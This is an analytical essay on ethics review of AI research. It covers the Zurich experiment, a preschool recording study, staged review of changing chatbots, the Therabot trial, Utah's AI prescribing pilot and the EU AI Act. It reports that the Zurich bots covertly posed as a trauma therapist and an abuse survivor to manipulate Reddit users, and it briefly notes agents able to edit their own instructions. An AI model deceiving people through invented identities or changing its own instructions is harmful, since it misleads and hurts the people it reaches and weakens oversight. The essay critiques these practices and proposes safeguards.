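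In *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies*, Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues (2025) compare experiments like the Zurich one with medical challenge studies, in which doctors deliberately infect healthy volunteers to test a vaccine. Standards for those studies require researchers to verify that no other method would give equivalent results and to document failed attempts to use alternatives. Under the same standards, researchers studying persuasion would first have to run the experiment with consenting participants. If that gave a clear answer, the covert version would be unnecessary. The comparison is also uncomfortable for the Zurich team because its subjects, unlike those in medical challenge studies, had not volunteered.

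The researchers' claim of low risk depends on comparing the study with ordinary life. People on anonymous forums already meet liars and bots, so a few more might seem to make little difference. Samia Hurst, a bioethicist at the University of Geneva, told Horizons that the AI's pose as a trauma therapist would probably have taken the study out of the low-risk category, since people don't share traumatic events in everyday life. I find this only partly convincing, because many people do share them on Reddit. A better objection is that a post about sexual violence attracts people who have experienced it, and an invented survivor who plays down the harm could hurt them in a way that a bot arguing about public transit would not.

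The committee's reply passed on the researchers' view that the bot "did little harm", but nobody could know whether that was true. The view can't have rested on evidence from the people concerned, because nobody had yet told them about the experiment. A participant who feels upset in a normal study can tell the researchers, but these people didn't know there were any researchers to tell. When they found out, many were angry. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, cited their reaction as evidence of harm in Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*.

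People came to the forum to be challenged under rules that promised them human opponents. Linux developers likewise agree to receive patches only if they are sent in good faith.

### Would the study have met the US conditions?

The Common Rule doesn't govern a Swiss study without US federal support, but it is a useful test because a committee must find that all five of its conditions for waiving consent hold. If the invented trauma stories raised the risk above minimal, the study would fail. If they didn't, the committee would still have to accept that the research could not practicably be done with consent. That could be argued for a live forum, but the earlier studies with volunteers make it difficult to defend.

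The condition on identifiable information raises a separate problem. A long posting history can sometimes reveal the real name behind a Reddit username, and the researchers had a model search those histories for personal traits. They said they had protected privacy by using only broad categories and a two-step process. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* notes that this doesn't fully match their preregistration, the plan they had filed in advance, which included instructions to use personal information to make arguments more persuasive. Even if personalization can't be studied without personal details, two of the team's three versions didn't use any, so it could have tested those on the forum and studied personalization with volunteers who knowingly shared their details.

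The condition on rights and welfare would probably have been the hardest to satisfy, because a committee can't waive rights set by a forum's rules or by law. This forum's rules gave users a right not to meet undisclosed bots, and data protection law may have given them a right not to have a stranger's software guess their ethnicity.

The debriefing was inadequate too. Hurst would have required the researchers to tell participants as soon as possible, explain why they had not asked for consent, and let them withdraw their data. Instead, the team told the moderators, who waited for the university's reply and informed the members 40 days after the team's first message. By then the researchers had drafted their results, so it was too late for members to keep their data out of that draft.

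A committee could have approved a different experiment on the same question, with the moderators' agreement, a general notice to members, no profiling and a message afterwards to everyone who had received a reply. The researchers would also have had to reject any comment in which the AI claimed an invented identity. Committees can't easily predict what a model will write, and Hurst admitted that, as a reviewer, she might not have foreseen that the AI would pose as a therapist or an abuse victim. A ban on invented identities doesn't depend on such predictions, and a person already reading every comment can enforce it.

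A ban on invented identities would make the experiment less realistic, because real propagandists use them. Researchers can still measure the effect of such identities on people who have agreed to be misled.

### Can a community be wronged?

The moderators wrote, "Community-level experiments impact communities, not just individuals." They meant that the forum is useful only while its members believe the others are people who mean what they say. Undisclosed bots weaken that belief even among members who never read any of the 1,783 comments. Sara Gilbert, research director of the Citizens and Technology Lab at Cornell University, asked whether the forum could still serve its purpose if people no longer trusted that they were talking to people.

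A review that counts only the people who received a reply will miss most of the harm, even if a community has no feelings and can be harmed only through its members. Communities can also make decisions that no single member can undo, such as the forum's ban on undisclosed AI. If one user had privately agreed to argue with a bot, the bot's comments would still have broken the rule, and everyone else in the thread would still have taken it for a person.

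Some readers at Retraction Watch made a different objection, that Reddit is already full of bots and the members' trust was misplaced. If so, that's a reason to warn the members or help the moderators find the bots, but it doesn't entitle a university to add more.

The Coalition for Independent Technology Research, a network that defends research on technology companies, argues in *A Case For Ethical and Transparent Research Experiments in the Public Interest* (2025) that the experiment also wronged the marginalized groups whom the bots impersonated and other researchers, who depend on public trust. It points out that companies have used earlier scandals as a reason to restrict independent research. Students who want to study Reddit honestly next year may be refused because of this experiment.

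Hurst compares the moderators to a school's administration, which researchers ask before studying pupils because it is responsible for protecting the school. Asking the moderators would have settled whether the experiment broke the forum's rules. They could also have told the team which subjects were too painful for a bot, and members would have had someone to complain to. One moderator told Retraction Watch that they were happy to give researchers data and help, especially when asked beforehand, but would not accept the manipulation of members.

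Like the workshop's organizers, the moderators could not have consented on behalf of each member. They can't change Reddit's rules, which forbid deceptive impersonation, and they have no special knowledge of data protection law. Even with their agreement, a committee would have had to judge the risk and decide whether to waive individual consent. Requests from universities also add to moderators' unpaid work.

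Moderators with a veto might also use it to block a study that would embarrass them. I think the veto should cover experiments that put bots or messages into a forum, but not every study of its public posts, because a researcher who only reads doesn't change the forum for the people in it. Observation can still cause distress. Retraction Watch's *Do you need informed consent to study public posts on social media?* describes a paper based on Reddit posts whose authors retracted it after the community complained.

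The Zurich team had at least one other sign that it was unwelcome. By the time it wrote to the moderators, Reddit had removed some of the team's accounts for violating the site's terms. Jaidka and Ahmed count 34 accounts, and the moderators listed only 13 as still active. If some of those removals came early in the experiment, the researchers should have stopped then and asked for permission.

### A classroom study that parents stopped

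University of Washington researchers told people about a study before it began, which led parents to object and the university to terminate the study at every site. A team called Cultivate Learning had planned to record preschool classrooms, using either a small camera worn by the lead teacher or a fixed one. The team would have used the video to develop AI tools that assess how well teachers and children interact. 404 Media's *Researchers Wanted Preschool Teachers to Wear Cameras to Train AI* reported the plan in May 2026. A university spokesperson said it was "not unusual to terminate a study in the early stages" in response to feedback.

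Parents received a poor explanation of a University of Washington study, though nobody deceived them. The *Parent/Guardian Permission Form* told them, "Your child’s classroom is participating in a research study," and only then asked for permission to include their child. At least one parent understood that a child would be in the study unless the family said no. If that was how it worked, the researchers would have counted a lost form as consent.

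Futurism reports that the form mentioned "cloud-based AI services" without naming a company, and promised to hide faces and names only "whenever possible". One parent said that the forms came only in English, though many families at the school were migrants whose first language wasn't English. Faith Boninger of the National Education Policy Center wanted to know who might receive the data, how long they would keep it and who was paying for the research.

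The form also could not give families a real choice. A camera on a teacher's chest records whoever walks in front of it, so a child whose parents refused would probably still be on the video, perhaps with a blurred face. As in the forum, one person can't consent for everyone who shares the space, and someone who refuses can't easily stay out of the study. The researchers could have avoided much of this problem by recording only in classrooms where every family had agreed, or by filming when children whose families had not agreed were elsewhere.

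Asking first can stop a useful study, and the Zurich researchers might see this case as confirmation. Better tools for training preschool teachers might have been worth having. But the preschool team could have answered most of the parents' questions on the form, in several languages, before sending it out. A revised study could still ask the same families again. The members of r/changemyview could not raise questions until the Zurich experiment was over.

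## How much review a prototype needs

According to the forum's moderators, the Zurich researchers switched to personalized arguments after the ethics committee had reviewed a different plan. Few AI projects change that drastically, but most change often. After a committee approves the written plan, called a protocol, the student who runs a chatbot may rewrite its instructions, move it to a newer model and give it access to the web, all within two weeks. Requiring approval for every change stalls the project, but if the committee never hears of the changes, participants may end up talking to a system that nobody reviewed.

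### Which changes need an amendment

In the US, Michigan State University requires advance approval for every change to a non-exempt study, "no matter how minor", and handles exempt studies separately. Under Johns Hopkins Medicine's *103.9 Organization Policy on Review of Changes in Approved Research* (2025), changes can include revisions to the protocol, the consent form or other committee-approved documents.

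Whether a change to a chatbot needs an amendment therefore depends partly on how much detail the group put in its protocol. If the protocol names the model and reproduces the chatbot's instructions, changing either clearly changes an approved document. If it describes only "a chatbot that gives study advice", the group can replace almost everything without changing the text. The committee could object that the research had changed, but only if it found out. This is a bad incentive, because a group that tells the committee less has to go back to it less often.

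Some changes, such as recruiting schoolchildren or rewriting the consent form, need approval however vague the protocol is. HHS told a cancer trials program that when new information about risks changes what participants must be told, researchers can't enroll anyone new until the committee approves the new consent form. Suppose a student finds in the second week that a study-advice chatbot sometimes invents exam dates. If the consent form doesn't mention such errors, the student should stop recruiting until it does.

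A group is most likely to miss changes that none of its members decided to make. A company may update a rented model without notice, and an agent may edit its own instructions, as Northeastern's agents could. An advisory committee's recommendation, published by HHS, divides departures from a protocol into those that someone chooses, those that the team foresees but can't prevent, and those that it discovers afterwards. An unannounced model update seems to belong in the last category, so the group should report it. But the group will discover the update only if it checks, for example by asking the chatbot the same fifty questions every morning and comparing the answers. It could also use a dated version of the model if the company offers one.

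Under the exception for immediate hazards, a student who sees the chatbot encouraging someone to stop eating can switch it off at once. The exception probably doesn't let the student put a repaired version online an hour later, because switching off the chatbot has already removed the hazard. University of Wisconsin–Madison's *Changes to eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to subjects* requires researchers to report such a change within 14 business days, or within five if the study tests a medical device.

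A committee can avoid most of these difficulties by approving a range of changes in advance. MRCT Center's *Framework for Review of Clinical Research Involving AI* (2025), written by a task force of committee staff, academics and company researchers, suggests asking whether a system is "locked" or keeps learning, what limits apply to its adaptation, and which changes in risk would require an amendment. For the study-advice chatbot, the protocol could let the student correct wording and add course information freely. The student could also adopt new versions of the same model once they passed the group's tests, and report these updates monthly. A new tool, a new audience, a memory of past conversations or a new subject such as health would need approval first. An edit within the approved range would not change the protocol, so even Michigan State's strict rule would allow it.

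### Review by stage of development

A committee can also approve a project one stage at a time. *Streamlining IRB review of AI human subjects research (AIHSR)* (Eto, Miller and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed proposal for doing this. Two of its four authors, Lifson and Vidal, work at the Mayo Clinic, and the proposal grew out of guidance on medical software. The research team must first state what the system is for, who will use it, in what setting, and which decisions its output must not be used to make. The project then goes through three stages.

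| Stage | What the group may do | What it may not do | Evidence for moving on |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Discovery | Train and adjust the system, usually on existing data | Give its output to participants or decision-makers, or claim that it works in practice | A defined function and an established link between the data and the outcome it is meant to predict |
| 2. Validation | Let people review, rate and compare its output | Let the output influence real decisions or enter official records | Tests on diverse populations, a formal risk assessment, control of versions, and reports on how people use it |
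| 3. Real-world research | Let the output influence what happens to people | Go beyond the approved use | For release outside research: staff training materials, a monitoring plan, procedures for incidents, and regular performance reports broken down by group |

The group must submit a modification or a new application before it enters the next stage. A project can also return to an earlier stage. Review is strictest in Stage 3, where people must be able to contest or override the system's output without penalty and should normally know that AI is involved. A monitoring plan must state what the group will measure and how often, who will act on the results, and which results will lead the group to change, suspend or end the study. The group also needs a plan for shutting the system down when the study ends or stops early.

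This is a sensible way to divide up a long project, since a committee can't judge at the start how a system will treat patients months later. But Eto and colleagues set no figures for how accurate or safe a system must be before it moves to the next stage, which leaves the hardest question to each committee.

The stages also fit prediction systems better than chatbots. A model that scores students' risk of failing can run for months before any adviser sees a score, whereas a chatbot's output goes straight to the person it might affect. If twenty students ask a chatbot how to plan their revision, the study looks like Stage 2, because the group is checking how the system behaves with real people, but it looks like Stage 3 as soon as one of them follows the advice. The group could keep the test in Stage 2 by giving the students invented problems to ask about.

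A group that rents a model has no Stage 1 records of its own, because a company trained the model and may not disclose how. The MRCT Center accepts that committees will sometimes have incomplete information about commercial systems. The group can compensate only by testing more thoroughly itself.

The review stages fit agents worst. Eto and colleagues increase scrutiny when a system begins to influence people's rights, opportunities, treatment or access to services. AI Village's thank-you email to Rob Pike affected none of these, so it would not have increased scrutiny. A committee that used the stages for agents would also need to ask whom the system can reach.

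The evidence for the framework is mostly feedback. Between October 2024 and November 2025, its developers presented it at more than 28 institutions and conferences, where they took notes as people thought aloud about fictitious studies. They report that at least 21 institutions have adopted or adapted it, and they quote attendees who were grateful for it. This is good evidence that committees want such a tool, but it doesn't show that committees using the framework catch more dangerous studies or approve harmless ones faster.

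*A practical guide to the implementation of AI in orthopaedic research* calls three-stage review "an emerging gold standard", but there is less independent agreement on it than that phrase suggests. The MRCT Center's task force took its stages from a 2024 paper by Eto, Lifson and Vidal, the first two of whom sat on the task force. The University of Washington says it largely based its guidance on that paper and the task force's framework.

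Washington's guidance, in force since August 2025, shows how the stages work in practice. It covers research led by the medical school's investigators if the research recruits the university's patients or uses its medical data. The committee reviews one stage at a time. It can usually give the first two stages expedited review, while the third is more likely to go to a full meeting. It generally consults AI specialists from the second stage on.

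The University of Pennsylvania (2026) divides projects by the setting in which the system runs. Its four phases are model development, proof of concept in an "almost real" environment, a pilot on a real project in a protected environment, and a real-world pilot, in which people use the system while the group may still be retraining it. A chatbot with twenty recruited users would probably be a pilot, and the same chatbot on an open website would probably be a real-world pilot. These phases suit student prototypes because they allow for a system that changes while people use it. But the university doesn't specify what evidence would justify moving from one phase to the next, so a group would have to propose its own.

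### Oxford's review of its own process

*Ethics Review of AI research* (Kerasidou, Melham and colleagues, 2025) describes how the University of Oxford consulted its own researchers about the way its committees should handle AI. In 2023, Oxford's central research ethics committee began examining whether its procedures suited the growing number of AI projects. After reading existing guidance and hearing from outside speakers, it held a half-day workshop in March 2024 with a university network on AI in health and care. The participants included committee members, clinicians, computer scientists, engineers, statisticians, social scientists, lawyers and philosophers. Four committee members and four researchers who had applied for ethics approval opened the discussion by describing what worked and what didn't.

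The participants thought that the existing structure was sound but too slow for projects whose methods change. One example was a study for which the best AI technique changes between approval and the first day of work. The workshop led to seven recommendations:

1. Work out which types of AI research are high or low risk, and revisit the criteria periodically.
2. Set up a specialist advisory panel with members from several disciplines.
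3. Train committee members in AI.
4. Develop clear explanations of AI for participants, together with researchers and groups that represent patients and the public.
5. Keep a register of studies that develop or use AI, with the outcomes of their reviews.
6. Try out rolling review, meaning review repeated as a project changes, for projects likely to change significantly.
7. Evaluate rolling review, including whether ordinary amendments and annual reports could do the same job.

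When the article came out in December 2025, 21 months after the workshop, Oxford was setting up the panel and the register and considering how to train its members. It was still monitoring AI applications to find out whether rolling review, the recommendation that most directly addresses changing prototypes, would be useful.

The article reports a workshop discussion and does not test the recommendations. All 25 authors took part in the workshop, and together with three people they thank, they make up most or all of the known participants. A health network co-organized the workshop, so the discussion may have missed problems that arise with a bot on a forum. Research participants and members of the public do not appear to have taken part. The authors also note that generative AI was less widespread at the time. The register could eventually provide better evidence, especially if it recorded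 what went wrong after approval as well as what the committee decided.

### Does AI need rules of its own?

The Oxford participants debated "AI exceptionalism", the view that AI differs enough from other research methods to need its own ethical and regulatory system. The main argument for it is that if a system learns from experience and produces results its builders can't explain, it may be unclear who is responsible for those results. Some participants replied that researchers accept this uncertainty when they choose to use such a system, and so remain accountable.

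A university group can usually decline to run a research prototype, restrict it or test it for longer, and nobody outside the group has that choice. Being unable to predict what the prototype will write is a reason to limit whom it can write to, but the supervisor is no less responsible for letting it write.

Kerasidou and colleagues report general agreement that the established principles, such as avoiding harm and respecting people's choices, still apply. But AI prototypes can change more quickly than other study materials. A committee can assume that participants will see the same questionnaire in October as in March, but it can't assume the same of a chatbot. Committees therefore need new procedures, though they can apply the same principles.

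Some participants also warned that committees might be too strict because AI is new. They thought that using AI shouldn't by itself determine how much scrutiny a project gets. A new AI diagnostic tool might well be high risk, but a project that uses AI to help turn research findings into art probably isn't. Sending every AI project to a full meeting causes delays, and members who spend their time on transcription software have less for a bot that talks to people in distress. Researchers may also learn to describe their projects without mentioning AI.

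In *IRB Review of AI in Medical Research*, Huang (2026), who reviews AI studies for Emory University's committee, suggests that reviewers ask first whether a problem with the AI could affect participants, and then whether it could change what the committee requires or decides. The slides give Huang's personal view, not the university's policy. If a fixed model outlines brain tumors on old scans and nobody uses the results to treat patients, its mistakes are a scientific problem. A chatbot that gives patients unscripted advice about a cancer diagnosis could hurt someone with a single error. Huang would normally send a study to an AI expert if participants talk directly to a generative system without a fixed script, if the system influences decisions about them, or if it can act on its own in ways that affect them.

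Most student chatbots would meet the first of those conditions, but that doesn't mean they are high risk. The expert only advises the committee, and may quickly conclude that a chatbot about library opening hours is harmless.

### What universities ask on their forms

In September 2025, five months before its researchers ran their agents, Northeastern University announced a pilot form for human research that uses AI (*New Form*, 2025). Researchers submit it with an exempt or non-exempt application, or when they add AI to an existing study. They have to explain, among other things, the risk of bias or invented answers and how they will tell participants about the AI. The university says the form doesn't change what it expects of a study. Its examples of when to use the form include AI transcription, chatbots that are part of an intervention and AI-generated study materials. None of these is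 an agent that acts on its own, so a student with such an agent might not realize the form applies.

The University of Michigan names agentic AI among its examples. It advises researchers to state whether a system is fixed, adaptive or subject to only limited human oversight, and how they will handle errors. The University of Pennsylvania's committee asks in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Human Research* whether the technology will "inform" or "drive" decisions, and how researchers will monitor conversations and pass difficult ones to a person.

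NC State University's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Generative AI (GAI)* is the most useful of these documents for a group with a chatbot. Researchers there must describe the whole planned interaction, preferably with scripts and screenshots, and state which phase the project is in. They must also document the limits they have set for the system, including cut-offs and things it will not do. A committee that knows these limits can later tell whether a change exceeds them.

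San Diego State University's *Using AI in Human Subjects Research* concentrates more on data and suppliers. It requires the names of vendors and platforms, a statement on bias, an addition to the consent script and a monitoring plan. The university may restrict or refuse systems that make high-stakes decisions about participants without meaningful human oversight. Regis College's *IRB AI Policy* requires both the principal investigator and the adviser to sign a pledge to follow the policy before they submit a protocol. A signature doesn't prove that the adviser has looked at the system, but an adviser who signed can't later claim not to have known that the project used AI.

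Most of these questions concern data, bias and disclosure, which matter for any AI study. A group with an agent should also list, without being asked, every account and tool the agent can use, everyone it can contact, the changes the group expects to make, and the names of the people who can switch it off.

### Do committees have the expertise?

A good form helps only if someone on the committee understands the answers. In 2022, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research institute, examined ethics review of AI in *Looking before we leap*. As Kerasidou and colleagues summarize it, many researchers and committees lacked guidance on AI research and relied on data protection law instead. The institute warned that this could reduce ethical questions to data governance. In a chatbot study, for example, a committee might check carefully how the group stores transcripts but never ask what the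 chatbot tells a suicidal user.

More recent evidence is more about how reviewers feel than what they can do. In 2023, Makridis and colleagues reported on a pilot that gave review committees in the US veterans' health system additional questions about AI. Eto and colleagues object that the pilot measured outcomes such as how easy reviewers found the assessment, not whether the questions changed any decision or improved protection. The objection is fair, but it applies equally to their own work. Eto, who developed a companion guide to AI risks, claims in *AI HSR Risk Reference Tool* that the guide raised reviewers' confidence by 21% at more than 23 institutions, but does not explain how this was measured. Reviewers can also become more confident without getting better at spotting a dangerous prototype.

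A better test would be to give several committees the same protocols, some with serious hidden faults, and count how many faults each committee found with and without the tool. The fictitious studies that Eto and colleagues used in their presentations could have served this purpose.

Committees sometimes lack expertise even in long-established fields. *Challenges of Conducting Risk‐Benefit Analysis of Early Phase Clinical Trials* reports a national survey of US committee chairs. Of the 130 committees that reviewed neurology trials, 27 (21%) had no member with expertise in neurological diseases. The survey didn't cover AI, but neurology is a standard medical specialty, and committees probably haven't found it easier to recruit people who understand language model agents.

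Some universities have set procedures for consulting specialists. Emory adds an AI expert's review when a study raises concerns that need one, and the University of Pennsylvania sends clinical AI research at its hospitals to a separate AI governance committee. Oxford's panel would advise all of the university's committees. At a small university, the only person who understands agents may be the supervisor of the project under review, who can't advise on it. Several universities could share a panel to avoid this.

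Staff time is probably a bigger obstacle to rolling review. Joel Jiehao Seah, who studies research ethics at the National University of Singapore, says in *Ethical Controversy Over Researchers — and Soon, IRBs — Using AI Tools* that some US committee offices are "quite literally, an office of one". If that person spent half an hour a month on each of forty AI projects, the reviews would take twenty hours a month. Rolling review is practical only for the few projects that both change often and can hurt someone, so a university needs to sort its projects by risk before it can offer it.

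### One chatbot in four steps

Suppose a master's student builds a chatbot on a rented model to find out whether it helps undergraduates plan their revision. The group tests it, then recruits twenty students, then opens it to the public, and finally lets it send email. A reasonable plan would be:

| Step | New risk | Review | Safeguards | Stop if |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Tests inside the group | Private material reaches the model's provider | None if the group only looks for faults; ask the committee if it will study colleagues' reactions | Invented questions and no student records | The chatbot gives dangerous advice; recruit nobody until it passes a new test |
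| Twenty recruited adults | Bad advice on real problems; private disclosures | Application before recruitment, probably exempt or expedited, with an AI expert's advice | Consent, a fixed model version, a person to contact, and someone to read every transcript the same day | A participant is distressed or gets harmful advice, or the model changes unexpectedly |
| Open website | Children, people in crisis, and more conversations than anyone can read | Amendment or new application; full committee if the risk may be more than minimal | A notice and consent on the first screen, a daily limit, and opening hours | Nobody is on call, a child appears to be using it, or it gives harmful advice |
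| Agent that emails outsiders | Unwanted contact; disclosure of a user's affairs to a third person | New application and a security review | A list of permitted recipients, and a person who approves each first email | It contacts anyone else, reveals private information or gets around a block |

The student shouldn't write all the test questions for the first step, because people tend to test for the faults they have already thought of. A postdoc could write a hundred, including some from imaginary users who want to cheat, have stopped sleeping or mention suicide. The group should decide beforehand which answers count as failures. It should also settle what range of changes the protocol will permit, while changes are still easy to make.

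In the second step, participants could ask about invented problems for the first week and their own problems for the second. Under the three-stage framework, the change would take the project from validation to real-world research, so the application should describe both weeks. The committee might approve the second week on condition that the first goes well. Each participant should have a quick way to report a concern or ask for a person, as NC State University recommends. If twenty participants have five conversations each, someone can read the hundred transcripts in a little over three hours, at two minutes each.

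The trial can reveal that the chatbot is unsafe, but even if none of the hundred conversations goes seriously wrong, it can't establish that the chatbot is ready for an unlimited public. When there are no failures in *n* independent conversations, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. For a hundred conversations, that is 3%, so a website with a thousand conversations a week could have up to thirty serious failures a week without contradicting the trial. This limit also holds only if visitors resemble the volunteers, and they won't.

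For that reason the website should start with a limit of perhaps thirty conversations a day, which the student can read in an hour, and should close when nobody is on call. The group can raise the limit as transcripts accumulate, and will eventually have to read a random sample instead of everything. The exemption for harmless behavioral studies covers only adults, so it doesn't apply to a site that children can use. Requiring a university login for the first month would keep out most children and let the group see how the chatbot works with people the group didn't select.

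The move to email may involve the smallest technical change of all. The student might only need to connect a mailbox, and could keep the model and most of the instructions. But suppose a user tells the chatbot about an illness, and the agent mentions it in an email asking the user's tutor for an extension. The user agreed only to a conversation with software, and the tutor never agreed to take part. A committee that approved the website hasn't considered either problem. The agent should show the user each email that concerns them before it goes to the group for approval.

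The operator can stop the system at any time, but the supervisor should decide when it restarts. If the cause was a fault that the protocol didn't anticipate, the committee should approve the repair first. The group may also need to return to an earlier stage of testing. For example, a chatbot that gave harmful advice on the open website should go back to recruited users, who have agreed to be part of a test. The group should also tell the affected visitors if it can reach them.

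## Medical and AI law alongside ethics review

An ethics committee can approve a study even if using its prototype would be unlawful. Committees apply the rules on research with people, while other laws govern the prototype itself, and some require permission from an authority outside the university. AI groups can easily overlook US medical device law, which can cover a chatbot that talks about health, and the European Union's AI Act, which covers AI systems in general but exempts some research.

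### When a chatbot becomes a medical device

In the United States, software can be a medical device if its makers intend it to diagnose, treat, prevent or monitor an illness. To decide whether a tool qualifies, UMass Lowell's *Human Subjects Research Involving Artificial Intelligence* advises researchers to start from what the tool is for, what they claim about it and how people will use its output. A group that recruits people with depression and measures whether their symptoms improve when they use its chatbot is testing a treatment, even if it calls the chatbot a "wellness" or "research only" tool.

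If the master's student with the study-advice chatbot adds tips on sleep, exercise and stress for healthy students, the chatbot is probably a general wellness product, meaning a low-risk product that encourages a healthy lifestyle. If the student also has it ask about symptoms and tell users that they seem to have an anxiety disorder, it is probably a medical device. The student could make that change with one paragraph of instructions.

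A tool can be a medical device even if a student built it and nobody sells it. If the tool has a medical purpose, calling the study a "feasibility" study doesn't exempt it. The group has a stronger argument that the device rules don't apply if it tests only whether healthy adults can use the software reliably, and the software gives no diagnosis or treatment.

A device under clinical study is an investigational device, and what the investigator must do next depends on the risk:

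- Some studies are exempt from the investigational device rules, and the investigator has to explain why.
- In a nonsignificant-risk study, the ethics committee must agree with that classification. The investigator doesn't apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but a shorter set of its rules still applies. These include labeling the device as investigational, obtaining consent, monitoring the study, keeping records and not promoting the device as safe or effective.
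- In a significant-risk study, the FDA must also approve an investigational device exemption before the study begins. Despite its name, this is a permission to use an unapproved device in research.

Investigators must also report serious unexpected harm from the device to the committee within ten working days.

UMass Lowell warns researchers not to justify classifying a device as nonsignificant risk by just writing "minimal risk". Minimal risk is defined by comparison with the risks of daily life, whereas significant risk depends on whether the device could seriously harm someone's health, safety or welfare. A study can qualify for expedited review under the Common Rule and still involve an investigational device, so the investigator has to answer both questions.

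### The Therabot trial

Therabot, a therapy chatbot from Nicholas Jacobson's laboratory at Dartmouth College, clearly had a medical purpose. The laboratory has been developing it since 2019, according to Dartmouth's *Nicholas Jacobson Recognized for Foundational Therabot Trial* (2026). Building it took much more work than writing a page of instructions for a commercial model. The Mental Elf's *GenAI chatbots can treat clinical level mental health symptoms* reports that the work took more than 100,000 hours and included fine-tuning a language model on therapy dialogues selected by experts.

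The team published the results of a randomized trial in March 2025 (Heinz, Mackin and Trudeau, *Randomized trial of a generative AI chatbot for mental health treatment*). They recruited 210 adults across the United States through advertisements on Meta's platforms. The participants had major depression or generalized anxiety disorder, or were at high risk of an eating disorder. The team randomly assigned 106 to Therabot and 104 to a waiting list. Therabot prompted its users every day for four weeks, and they could keep using it without prompts for another four.

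After four weeks, Therabot users' scores on a 27-point depression questionnaire had fallen by an average of 6.1 points, compared with 2.6 in the waiting-list group. After eight weeks, the falls were 7.9 and 4.2. A fall of five points is usually enough to matter to a patient. At four weeks, the groups differed by 0.84 standard deviations on anxiety, which is large by the usual rule of thumb, and by 0.82 on concern about weight.

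These are good results for a first trial, but the participants knew which group they were in, and people on a waiting list get neither attention nor a reason to expect improvement. The sample was also well educated and probably open to AI. Jacobson told the student newspaper The Dartmouth (*Q&A with Geisel professor and AI therapy researcher Nicholas Jacobson*, 2025) that the improvements were as large as those from good in-person therapy over a longer period, such as 16 weeks. The trial didn't compare Therabot with a therapist, so it can't establish that the two are equally good. Jacobson wanted to run that comparison next, to support an application for FDA clearance. He also warned that the results apply only to Therabot, so a student group can't cite them as evidence that its own chatbot is safe.

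### Reading every message

Staff checked Therabot's replies after it sent them and contacted participants to correct any inappropriate ones. They stepped in 15 times over safety concerns and 13 times to correct the chatbot. The Mental Elf mentions trained personnel doing the checks, while MedPath's *First clinical trial shows AI therapy bot effective for depression and anxiety* reports that Jacobson personally monitored all the messages, with the participants' consent. If he did, he supervised far more closely than the mentors in the misconduct files.

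*Safety Mechanisms and Risk Mitigation in Generative AI Mental Health Chatbots*, a review of studies of these chatbots, rates Therabot's human oversight as the most rigorous. Most other studies reported no human monitoring during the treatment. But checking a reply after it is sent can only limit the harm, because the participant has already read it. In one other study, trained counselors supervised the chatbot in real time.

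MedPath notes that this level of supervision would be hard to keep up in a widely used product. Participants in the trial sent an average of 260 messages each, or about 27,600 in total, and staff had to step in roughly once per thousand messages. If checking a message and its reply takes ten seconds, one person could check them all in about 77 hours. With 100,000 users writing as much over eight weeks, the same work would take about 225 people reading full time. Discussing the shortage of therapists in MPR News' *The (artificial intelligence) therapist can see you now* (2025), Jacobson remarked that humans don't scale well. The same is true of people who check a chatbot's messages.

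Software could select the messages that people need to read. *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot* describes a pilot in which 8% of participants triggered at least one automatic safety alert. A clinician reviewed every alert, and none was urgent enough for a phone call. But the pilot excluded people with suicidal thoughts, so it doesn't show how much work the alerts would create among those who most need monitoring. A group that relies on alerts should also read a sample of the conversations that triggered none, to learn what the software misses.

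For now, a university group should admit only as many users as its staff can monitor. Michael Heinz, the trial's first author, said that no generative AI was ready to work fully on its own in mental health care.

### Utah's acne pilot

A pilot that began in Utah on October 5, 2026, lets an app issue initial acne prescriptions (Bruce, 2026, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*). Utah normally allows only licensed professionals to prescribe, but it set that law aside for the pilot. Nolla Health, a private company, charges $4.99 a month for the app. Patients photograph their faces and enter their medical history, and the software scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. Doctors check every decision at first and fewer later.

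HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor's Visit In One State* (2026) describes three stages of review. For the first 100 patients, doctors check each prescription before it goes to a pharmacy. For the next 400, the software sends prescriptions itself and a doctor reviews them weekly. After that, a doctor checks at least 10% of prescriptions once a month.

The company must meet set standards before each reduction in oversight. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* requires two doctors to approve each prescription in the first stage. To leave that stage, the software must agree with the doctors at least 95% of the time and refuse every case it should, such as a pregnant patient. A severe adverse event returns the pilot to full review. A university committee that uses Eto and colleagues' stages could add numerical thresholds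 like these.

Utah's 10% sample is reasonable for acne creams, whose most likely side effects are redness and peeling, but too small for conversations with people who may be suicidal. If Therabot's staff had read a random tenth of its messages, they would have found only about three of the 28 problems that made them step in.

A prescription can also wait for a doctor, but someone who writes to a therapy chatbot at two in the morning expects an answer right away. A university group could get closer to Utah's first stage by making its chatbot available only when a counselor is on duty to follow the conversations.

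Utah's state office accepts that its agreements don't affect the FDA's authority over software and devices. Winship Cancer Institute's *Researchers explore legal and ethical questions raised by Utah AI prescription pilot* describes an article on whether the AI system in an earlier Utah pilot, which renews existing prescriptions, should go through FDA review as a medical device. University researchers who wanted to study Nolla's patients would probably also need an ethics committee's approval.

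The state's medical licensing board had protested that nobody consulted it about the renewal pilot. Nolla met with the board before the state approved its app, and a doctor chosen by the board now oversees the reviews. John Whyte, the chief executive of the American Medical Association, still doubts that AI can meet the standards for practicing medicine on its own.

### The AI Act's research exemptions

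The AI Act contains two exemptions for research. Article 2(6) exempts AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its first use, or starting to use it oneself, for its intended purpose. Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before a system goes on the market or into service. This work must comply with other EU law, and the exemption doesn't cover "testing in real world conditions".

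The exemption in Article 2(6) probably covers a bot that a group builds only to measure how people argue and switches off afterwards. It is less likely to cover the study-advice chatbot if the group also built it to help students. If the department keeps the chatbot running after the study because students like it, research is no longer its sole purpose.

The limit on real-world testing appears only in Article 2(8), which the Act's preamble links to product-oriented research. A group could therefore argue that a pure research system stays exempt even when members of the public use it. This argument is plausible, but relying on it without legal advice would be unwise, especially if the group hopes to turn the system into a product.

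### Testing in real-world conditions

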